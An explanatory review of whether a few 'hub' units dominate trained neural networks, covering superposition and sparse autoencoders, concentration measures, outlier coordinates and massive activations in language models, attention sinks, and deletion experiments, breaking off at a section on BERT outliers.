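# Hub features in trained neural networks: do a few units dominate internal computation?

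## What a hub is and how dominance can be measured

A neural network consists of many simple numerical parts, whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. In a trained network, a few parts take values thousands of times larger than the rest. Some connect to much more of the network than their neighbors do, and removing some does far more harm than removing others. Researchers call such parts hubs, a word that network science also applies to busy airports and well-connected brain regions. If a few hubs dominated a network's computation, anyone who wanted to understand the network, or to check it for dangerous behavior, could start with those few and ignore most of the rest. Whether they do dominate depends largely on how one defines a hub, because the word covers at least four properties, and a part can have one without the others.

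### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model as a shared channel, the residual stream, with layers attached to it. Each token position has its own vector in the stream, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

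Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, often called MLPs. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It then adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the residual stream. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Each neuron measures how well the incoming vector matches a fixed direction, applies a nonlinear function to that measurement, and adds its own output direction to the stream in proportion to the result.

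Before a layer takes in the residual vector, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. Many recent models divide each coordinate by the root-mean-square of all of them and then multiply by a learned gain. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis for simplicity, but it matters a lot for hubs. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 1,000. The root-mean-square is then about 15.7, so every ordinary coordinate enters the next layer at roughly a sixteenth of the size it would have without the extreme coordinate. One extreme coordinate can thus affect everything a layer takes in. Their simplified analysis gives no reason to expect such coordinates, because rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior.

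### From neurons to features

Neurons may be a poor choice of unit for finding hubs, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons.

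In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a tiny network trained to represent five input features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon, with some interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other even when they share dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Superposition is probably not the only cause of neurons with mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which it could not occur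 and still found such neurons, because covering two concepts vaguely can reduce prediction error more than covering one precisely.

If concepts are directions, one needs a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that feature is active, and b is a constant. The encoder computes the strengths as f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up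 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No neuron was as specific to Arabic script, and the neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responded to a mix of non-English languages.

A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Each feature in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) has two vectors, an encoder vector that determines when the feature switches on and a decoder vector that it adds to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the outputs of all downstream feed-forward layers.

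Features depend on the auxiliary model as well as the network, and some closely match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many features that are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model they report on, these copies made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all feature activations. The copies also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the other features varied more. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, although its weaker ones were not. Neurons therefore remain candidates for hubs, and a claim about hub features may partly be a claim about neurons.

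### Four senses of "hub"

A unit here is any part of a network, whether a coordinate of the residual stream, a single weight, a neuron, an attention head or a feature. A unit may count as a hub because it is unusually large, because it has unusually many connections (a high degree), because removing it does unusual damage, or because unusually many tasks use it. A different unit could rank first on each of these four measures in the same network. Consider a hypothetical network that answers 100 test questions correctly, 60 of them from task 1 and 10 from each of tasks 2 to 5.

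| Unit | Value when active | Outgoing connections | Questions lost if removed | Tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Unit A has an activation of 1,000 on every input, but its one connection raises the score of every candidate answer by the same amount, so the ranking never changes. Unit B sends a signal to fifty other units during task 2, but the connections are too weak to change any answer. Unit C supplies the one fact that task 1 depends on. Unit D takes part in all five tasks, but it has a twin that supplies the same signal, and either one is enough. Deleting D alone therefore has no effect, while deleting both makes the network get all 100 questions wrong.

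To count a neuron's connections in a real transformer, a researcher has to choose which ones to include. Nearly every neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream, so a raw count is the same for nearly all of them. Neuroscientists face a similar choice. *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution* (Betzel, 2020) describes node strength, which adds up the weights of a node's connections instead of counting them, and the participation coefficient, which is high when the connections spread across different modules of the network. Maps of learned features link two features either because they tend to be active together or because one appears to affect the other, and a hub on one kind of map may not be a hub on the other.

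Unit A's value is always 1,000, so it carries no information about the input, but the network may still need it. Suppose that during training the downstream units had acquired thresholds that work only when A is 1,000. Setting A to zero (zero ablation) would then make all of them misfire, while setting it to its average value (mean ablation) would change nothing. Whether a unit's value varies with the input therefore needs its own measurement, however the unit scores on the other four measures.

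### Measuring concentration

Some quantities, such as city populations, have no typical size. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town, while the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are more common than they would be under an exponential distribution. The best-known example is the power law, or Pareto distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum value. Doubling x then divides the density by the same factor whatever the starting value, which is what "scale-free" means. Newman shows that no other distribution has this property. When people call a network scale-free, they usually mean that the degrees of its nodes follow a power law. A log-normal distribution is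 also heavy-tailed and can look much like a power law over a limited range, but it is not scale-free.

Three numbers commonly summarize how concentrated a quantity is. The most direct is the share of the total that the top 1% of units hold. The Gini coefficient compares all units at once, and runs from 0, when every unit has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one unit has everything. The tail exponent α describes only the extreme end, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. (Some authors quote the exponent of the cumulative distribution instead, which is lower by one.)

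If 10,000 units have exponentially distributed values with a mean of 1, the top fraction P of units holds P(1 − ln P) of the total, so the top 1% holds 5.6%. For a Pareto distribution with the same mean and α = 2.5, Newman's formula for the share, P^((α−2)/(α−1)), gives 21.5%. The largest single value differs even more, at about 10 on average for the exponential and over 400 for the Pareto.

Yet both distributions have a Gini coefficient of 0.5. The Pareto distribution is more unequal at the top but more equal at the bottom, where the lower half of the units accounts for 21% of the total, against 15% for the exponential. These differences cancel exactly in the Gini coefficient, so the coefficient alone is weak evidence about hubs.

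The choice of what to add up can matter as much as the choice of measure. In the earlier example of one coordinate at 1,000 and 4,095 at 1, the large coordinate holds about 20% of the total if one adds absolute values and 99.6% if one adds squares, so only the sum of squares suggests that it dominates.

The traditional way to estimate a tail exponent, fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, can also give inaccurate results. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tried versions of this method on artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5 and got estimates between 1.19 and 2.57. Maximum-likelihood estimates, using the formula suited to each kind of data, were 2.49 and 2.50. Even the best-fitting power law may fit the data badly, so they also test whether a power law is plausible and compare it with alternatives such as the log-normal.

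### From network science to a testable claim

The expectation that a few hubs dominate a network comes largely from network science and biology. According to Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, Barabási and Albert proposed in 1999 that very different networks share a power-law distribution of degrees because new nodes attach preferentially to nodes that already have many links. *On the Origin of Biomolecular Networks* applies the hypothesis to the molecules of the cell, where hub proteins would have very many partners, and Betzel describes a small number of highly connected brain regions that also link to one another. It follows from the hypothesis that a network survives random damage, which mostly strikes poorly connected nodes, but falls apart when its hubs are targeted. The analogy gives a reason to look for hubs in trained networks, but not much more. Broido and Clauset (2019), in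 *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets and found the strongest grade of evidence for scale-free structure in only 4%; a log-normal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88%. Holme thinks that most network scientists by then cared more about whether a tail is heavy than about its exact form. Preferential attachment also does not usually describe how a transformer forms, since its units normally all exist before training begins.

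The claim that a few hubs dominate is testable only if it specifies the kind of unit, the sense of "hub", how many units count as "a few" (the top 1%, say) and the outcome those units supposedly account for. Damage is the hardest outcome to divide into shares, because the effects of deleting single units do not add up. If two units duplicate each other, deleting either one may do no damage while deleting both does a great deal, whereas ten indispensable units in a chain would each account for 100% of the damage. A fair test deletes the chosen units as a group, on inputs that were not used to choose them, and compares the loss with the loss from deleting the same number of random units of the same kind. If deleting the largest or best-connected 1% does little more damage than deleting a random 1%, the claim fails for that network, even if the distribution of unit sizes or connections has a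 heavy tail. If it does much more damage, the test still leaves open whether those units carry information about the input and whether a network trained from another random start has similar units.

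## Activation measurements: extreme values in a few coordinates

Size is the easiest of the four senses of "hub" to measure. Researchers run text through a model, record the residual stream after each layer and look for coordinates with values far outside the usual range. They have found such coordinates in nearly every language model they have examined, usually a handful and at most a few dozen out of hundreds or thousands. The literature has several names for them, which cover two rather different patterns. Some coordinates are fairly large at most tokens, while others are enormous at one or two tokens and ordinary everywhere else.

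### Coordinates that are large at most tokens

Early reports concerned BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. Each of its layers ends with a normalization step that multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found a few outlier coordinates in the layer outputs of six BERT-family models. It attributed these outliers to scaling factors and biases that are both large and in the same coordinate throughout the model. The pattern emerged early in training and also appeared in four other transformers, including GPT-2.

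Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, came to the subject from a puzzle about meaning. In the late layers of such models, any two words look almost identical by the usual measure, cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|)

This is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can calculate each coordinate's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models with 768 coordinates each. In the later layers, between one and five "rogue dimensions" supplied most of the similarity. The most extreme case was XLNet, where one coordinate in the final layer averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, while the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to roughly 460. Two tokens with a typical value in the large coordinate therefore have a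 cosine similarity of almost 0.99, even if they share little else.

The rogue dimensions varied between tokens, so they determined which pairs of tokens looked more alike than others, whereas a large constant would have raised all similarities together. When Timkey and van Schijndel left that one coordinate out of XLNet's final layer, the similarities computed from the other 767 explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. The rogue dimensions' values depended strongly on whether a token was a period and whether it came first in the text, so they carried information about the input, though of little interest. However, these dimensions dominated the similarity measure much more than they dominated the models. Zeroing the top coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions, and similarities agreed better with human judgments in almost all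 layers once the researchers had rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and spread.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found similar coordinates in larger models while trying to save memory by storing weights as 8-bit integers. To multiply in 8 bits, they also had to convert the activations. The standard method divides 127 by the largest value, multiplies every value by the result, and rounds. If the largest value is 60, the rounding step is 0.47, and everything smaller than about 0.24 becomes zero. A single outlier can therefore erase most of the information in the other values that share its scale.

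Dettmers and colleagues called a coordinate an "outlier feature" (unrelated to SAE features) if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The rise looks sudden when plotted against parameter count but smooth when plotted against perplexity. The thresholds call for some caution because the researchers chose them so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier. Zeroing these coordinates greatly impaired prediction, unlike zeroing the rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet.

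### Massive activations

The most extreme values are of the second kind. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define a massive activation as a single value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude. It belongs to one coordinate at one token. They first noticed such values in short sentences and then mapped them on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. Their three main examples were these:

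| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | first token; first period or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | first token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | first token; punctuation; words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

The other models examined showed much the same pattern. GPT-2 and MPT have massive activations only at the first token. LLaMA2-70B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 have them at the same kinds of tokens as Mixtral, and the largest values in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, mostly left the positions and sizes of these activations unchanged.

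In the LLaMA2-7B example, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values, four of which are massive. The magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues report at various ranks imply that these four make up at least 96% of the sum of squares, but only between 17% and 44% of the sum of absolute values. This dominance is very local, because all four values occur in two coordinates at two tokens, the first word and the first period. At every other token in the sentence, those coordinates have ordinary values.

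The values also hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. A typical coordinate, by contrast, averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Although 141 is hundreds of times the median, both large standard deviations are 5.5% of their means, as they would be if the two coordinates grew and shrank together by a common factor. Normalization removes a common factor, so almost none of this variation would reach later layers. The massive activations are therefore close to the hypothetical unit A, whose value was always 1,000. As with unit A, the network can still depend on them even though they are nearly constant. Zeroing them in LLaMA2-7B ruins the model, while setting them to their averages does no harm.

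Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether massive activations are the same as the outlier features described in 2022. Using the earlier thresholds, they found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations. The definitions partly guarantee this result. The older one requires a coordinate to be large at 6% or more of tokens, so a coordinate that is huge at only two tokens out of 4,096 (0.05%) cannot qualify. The check does show that coordinates 1415 and 2533 are not also moderately large at ordinary tokens. Later papers sometimes treat the two phenomena as one, so it is worth checking which one a claim about "outliers" concerns.

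Image models show the same two kinds of extreme values. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked most closely at three of these models. In CLIP and DINOv2, massive activations occurred in fixed coordinates but at patches that varied from image to image. The third, a masked autoencoder, had no massive activations, but one of its coordinates was uniformly large across patches.

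### What held up in more models

The claim that these values are near-constant rested mainly on two LLaMA models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the same definition to 18 models from several families. They confirmed that massive activations are few and occupy a few fixed coordinates. Replacing them with averages again changed perplexity very little, provided that the researchers used separate averages for the first token and for later tokens, because the two groups differ a lot in scale. One recent model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations.

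Other parts of the description did not hold for every model. In LLaMA2-7B the values appear at layer 2 and stay nearly the same until layer 30 (each numbered layer is an attention layer plus the feed-forward layer after it). In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models they keep growing with depth. Owen and colleagues suggest that this may come from an extra normalization step after each attention and feed-forward layer, which those models have and most others lack. The Gemma-3 values exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, the affected tokens included words like "polished" and "cold", not just punctuation and words with little meaning. Setting the values to zero was catastrophic in some models and harmless in others.

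Whether and where massive activations appear also depends on whether the text begins with a special start-of-sequence marker, which many models see throughout training. Gemma-7B and the Gemma-2 models showed massive activations only with the marker. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that Mistral-7B, given ordinary text without the marker, had them at the first period rather than the first word. When the marker was added, they appeared there instead of at the period.

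### How the spike gets in and out

Two papers from 2026 explain where the extreme values come from. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026; no overlap with the 2024 team) compared what each block adds to the residual stream with what the stream already contains. They count each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a block, so the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B make 64 blocks. They call the extreme values spikes and describe three stages in a spike's history.

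1. An early "step-up" block adds the extreme values. In LLaMA2-7B this is block 4, the feed-forward half of layer 2. Before it, the first token's vector is no larger than any other.
2. The residual stream carries the values forward, since whatever one block adds stays there until another block cancels it. The contributions of the middle blocks to the spike coordinates are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike, too small to alter it.
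3. A late "step-down" block adds values of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B this is block 62, the feed-forward half of layer 31, and it returns the coordinates to the normal range.

Other models differ in the details. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the values step up at block 14 and down at blocks 70 and 72. In Qwen2.5 14B, the step down takes four blocks. The late cancellation presumably matters because the model still has to predict the second token from the first token's vector, which would be of little use if it consisted almost entirely of a constant.

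Oh and colleagues had already traced the first stage to neurons inside the feed-forward layer. In Llama-3-8B, a few neurons in layer 2 have extreme activations at the start-of-sequence marker, and the layer's output matrix passes these on to the residual stream. The same happens in layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and in layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. Mixtral has eight alternative feed-forward networks in every layer and a router that assigns each token to two of them. In the layer where the spike appears, the router gives one of these networks almost all the weight for the marker.

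### Why a feed-forward layer can produce a spike

In most recent models the feed-forward layer is gated, so each neuron i has two input directions, gᵢ and uᵢ. If h is the normalized input, the neuron's activation is SiLU(gᵢ·h) times uᵢ·h. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. With Dₖᵢ for the weight from neuron i to coordinate k of the residual stream, the layer adds to that coordinate

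yₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ·h) · (uᵢ·h)

Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that at the spike tokens of LLaMA2-7B, SiLU changes the gate values very little. If one leaves it out, each neuron multiplies two linear functions of h, and the sum becomes a quadratic form:

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀUₖh, where Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

Only the symmetric part of Uₖ affects the result, namely Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors s₁, s₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and in those terms

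yₖ ≈ λ₁(s₁·h)² + λ₂(s₂·h)² + …

For most coordinates no eigenvalue stands out. For the spike coordinates, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so that a single term λ(s·h)² remains. Normalization gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates (the learned gains can be counted as part of the next matrix). If θ is the angle between h and s, then s·h = √d·cos θ, and

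yₖ ≈ λ · (√d · cos θ)² = λ · d · cos²θ

The paper prints the last line as λ·√d·cos θ, omitting the square on √d·cos θ. This does not follow from the line before it and appears to be a slip. With the square, an input whose cosine with s is 0.1 produces 1% of the maximum output rather than 10%, which is why the layer is so selective. The square also affects how unusual the weights have to be. To produce a spike of 2,557 with d = 4,096 and perfect alignment, λ must be about 0.62 by the corrected formula and about 40 by the printed one.

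All the spike coordinates of a model have nearly the same direction s, so an input that lines up with s produces large values in all of them at once. These values are in fixed proportions because each is the same d·cos²θ times that coordinate's own λ, whose sign decides whether the value is positive or negative. If cos²θ varies a little from text to text, all spike coordinates should vary by the same percentage. The 2024 measurements fit this well. Both spike coordinates varied by 5.5% in LLaMA2-7B, and the two in LLaMA2-13B varied by 1.1% and 1.0%.

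The large eigenvalue comes from the weights of a few neurons in one or two early layers. These neurons have abnormally large output weights Dₖᵢ to the spike coordinates, and their two input directions gᵢ and uᵢ are nearly parallel, so the product of the input's projections onto them is nearly a square. The same neurons therefore produce the largest values in the residual stream.

The direction s still has to match some tokens and not others. The first token is the clearest case. No other token precedes it, so in every attention head it attends only to itself, with a weight of 1. Attention then multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix, whatever the rest of the text contains. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, that matrix moves almost any vector toward s. They tested this by putting each vocabulary item in first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items produced a spike,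 and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose starting vectors had barely moved from their random initial values.

Periods and newlines reach the same state in a different way. Their starting vectors nearly align with the learned gains of the normalization step, so they are unusually large after normalization. In many early heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, so the model processes it almost as if it came first in the sequence.

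### A rival account: one gating coordinate

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, propose a simpler trigger. They fed random five-token sequences to LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 coordinates, and compared the inputs to the feed-forward layer that writes the spike. In their main example, coordinate 894 of the first token had a value of 8.8, and all its other coordinates had magnitudes below 2. At the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1. The resulting spikes reach about 400. They conclude that this one input coordinate, which they call the gating channel, controls whether a spike appears.

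To test this, they replaced the input with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution and swapped the largest number into coordinate 894. The output showed the usual spike pattern, but not when they swapped the largest number into coordinate 0 or 1742 instead. Making the tail heavier, which put a larger number in coordinate 894, raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

Their theorem explains how one coordinate could do this. Let the input be h = x·eᵢ + r, where x is the value of coordinate i, eᵢ is the unit vector along it and r is everything else, held fixed. As x grows, the output of any gated feed-forward layer approaches

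y ≈ x² · Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ

where ωⱼ is the direction in which neuron j writes, scaled to unit length. If the gate weight gⱼᵢ is positive, αⱼ equals gⱼᵢ·uⱼᵢ times the length of neuron j's output vector; otherwise it is zero. The reasoning is short. For large x, both input sums of a neuron are roughly proportional to x. SiLU passes the gate's sum if it is positive and removes it if it is negative, and the product of the two sums then grows with x².

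All this is true of every input coordinate, but for coordinate 894 a single neuron, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared αs, a larger share than any neuron has for any other coordinate of that layer. The output is then nearly a multiple of what neuron 1417 writes, and that neuron writes mainly to the few coordinates where the spike appears. The theorem concerns x going to infinity, and the observed value is 8.8, so the experiments have to show that 8.8 is large enough.

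Mao and colleagues also tested the assumption that SiLU changes the gate values very little. For the first token, they compared the vectors of gate values before and after SiLU by cosine similarity and ratio of lengths. Both measures would be 1 if SiLU left the values unchanged.

| Model | Gating coordinate | Sign of trigger | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 310 | positive | 0.97 | 0.81 |
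| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 717 | positive | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 894 | positive | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | negative | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | negative | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | negative | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They judge that only LLaMA-2-7B satisfies the assumption even approximately, and for the two Qwen-based models it is plainly wrong. This is a problem for the derivation, which leaves out SiLU for every neuron, but less so for the conclusion, because the test covers thousands of neurons and the spike depends on only a few. If those few have large positive gate values, SiLU barely changes them (SiLU(5) is 4.97). A quadratic form over the neurons that matter could therefore still hold in all six models, and the theorem of Mao and colleagues yields such a form.

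Both accounts therefore involve an early feed-forward layer, a few neurons, and growth with the square of the input. They disagree about whether the trigger is a direction spread over many coordinates or a single coordinate. The results of Mao and colleagues do not fully support their own account. In a further experiment on LLaMA-3.2-1B, they overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. At the coordinate's natural value of 8.8, the token received 89% of the attention on average. This share stayed about the same for every value down to −2.5, including zero, and fell only at −7.5 and below, to about 46%.

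So removing the gating signal does not remove its main consequence; that requires pushing the coordinate hard in the opposite direction. Perhaps other coordinates also contribute to the trigger, as they would if the trigger were a direction, or perhaps a much smaller spike is enough to attract attention. The spike was absent at −25, which fits the theorem's one-sided gate better than a purely quadratic response, since a quadratic response would produce the same spike at −25 as at 25. The natural next step would be to measure how much of the direction s lies along coordinate 310 in LLaMA-2-7B, the one model that both teams studied. If nearly all of it does, the two accounts are the same.

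Mao and colleagues choose the coordinate where the first and second tokens differ most, but they departed from this rule in QwQ-32B. Several of the top candidates in that model already had massive activations, so they chose the highest-ranked one that did not. They acknowledge that a few models may need an explanation involving several channels.

### From spike to attention sink

The spike is confined to one or two tokens, so it can affect the rest of the text only through attention. The model normalizes each token's activations before applying attention. In the earlier example of one coordinate at 1,000 and 4,095 at plus or minus 1, normalization reduces the spike to 63.9 and each of the others to 0.064 in magnitude. No normalized coordinate can exceed √4,096 = 64, so the spike is already within a fraction of a percent of the maximum.

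After normalization, the size of the spike barely matters. A spike of 1,055 instead of 1,000 becomes 63.88 instead of 63.87, and one of 10,000 becomes just under 64. The rest of the vector also has little effect on its direction. Two tokens with the same spike but unrelated values in the other 4,095 coordinates have a cosine similarity of about 0.996. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this in LLaMA2-7B, where the vectors of different spike tokens vary before the step-up block and point in almost the same direction after it. The same effect probably explains why Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that any two first tokens had similarities above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

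An attention head computes its weights from two vectors for each token, a query and a key, which are linear functions of the normalized vector. One token's score for another is the dot product of its own query and the other token's key, divided by a constant. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one. In LLaMA2-7B, ignoring the learned gains, normalization reduces the average spike values of 2,557 and −1,507 to about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 at the same token to 0.004. The key of a spike token is therefore very nearly 55 times one fixed vector minus 32 times another, so it is almost the same in every text.

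Training can easily exploit a key that never changes. If a head's queries all have a component along that key, the spike token gets a high score from every later token, whatever the text is about. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a high score can give the spike token most of the attention. Suppose a token can attend to 1,000 tokens, and the spike token has a score of 10 while the other 999 have a score of 0. The spike token then receives 96% of the attention, which makes it an attention sink.

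The attention patterns are consistent with this. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrates mostly on the two spike tokens from layer 3 onward, immediately after the spike appears. Attention scores tended to be negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for the spike tokens. Earlier work had described the first token as the sink, but these results showed that a period token later in the text can also be a sink, provided it has a massive activation.

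Only some heads behave this way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a head has a sink when its queries lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and has none when its queries are about equally close to both. Their main illustration is a two-dimensional t-SNE projection of one head of each kind. Because t-SNE distorts distances, this evidence is suggestive at best.

An attention head adds to each token a weighted average of "value" vectors. Like the keys, these are linear functions of the normalized vectors, so they are also nearly constant for the spike tokens that act as sinks. When Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output of LLaMA2-7B into the part from the spike tokens and the part from all other tokens, the spike-token part was almost identical across tokens and texts. A head that puts 96% of its weight on the sink therefore adds a near-constant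 vector plus 4% of what it would otherwise have contributed, which comes close to switching the head off. The largest values in the network carry almost no information about the text, but they indirectly affect how much information the heads move between other tokens.

The measured size of a sink should be compared with what even attention would produce. The first token can attend only to itself, the second only to itself and the first, and so on, so even attention favors early tokens. In a ten-token sentence, it would give the first token 29% on average. The 46% that remained after Mao and colleagues suppressed the spike may therefore reflect little of a true sink, depending on how long their sentences were.

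In standard models, sinks arise when normalizing the spike leads to a constant key, but they can also form without a spike. Owen and colleagues trained a small LLaMA-style model with a different function in place of normalization. The massive activations vanished, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, if less strongly.

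## Deletion experiments on dimensions, weights and neurons

Massive activations are huge and nearly constant, but that doesn't show whether a model needs them. Researchers test this by deleting them and comparing the model's predictions with those of the intact model. If the predictions get much worse, the intact model needed them.

Deleting a unit can disrupt a model even if the unit doesn't do the computing, just as cutting a computer's power cable stops programs that don't run in the cable. Deletion removes whatever information the unit carried, and it also gives the rest of the model inputs unlike any it received in training. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) raise this second problem about their own deletions in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, and treat the results as a stress test rather than a description of what a component normally does.

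Zero ablation removes a unit's whole value, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies with the input. Comparing them partly separates the effect of losing that part from the effect of losing the unit's average value. If zero ablation does great harm and mean ablation does none, the harm comes from losing the average.

### Massive activations: a constant, not a signal

Sun, Chen and colleagues tried both replacements on two LLaMA2 models. They changed the massive activations only at the layer where they first appear, and computed the averages over 100 texts from a separate collection.

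| Model | Measure | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity, WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy, five tasks | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity, WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy, five tasks | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so zeroing leaves no measurable ability. A model that merely lacked information could give each of LLaMA2's 32,000 vocabulary items the same probability, for a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged 7B model's perplexity is infinite, so it must be giving some correct words almost no probability. Its remaining parts are making confident errors, as one would expect if they had adapted during training to a constant that is now missing. Since the averages work as well as the real values, these models need a constant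 in those places, not a signal about the text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues put the averages at the same tokens where the spikes naturally occur, so they did not test whether the choice of token carries information. In LLaMA2-13B the spikes mark only the start of the text, but in LLaMA2-7B they also mark the first period or newline, which later layers could use. Not every model needs the constant, since Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the spikes was harmless in some models.

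### Outlier coordinates in BERT

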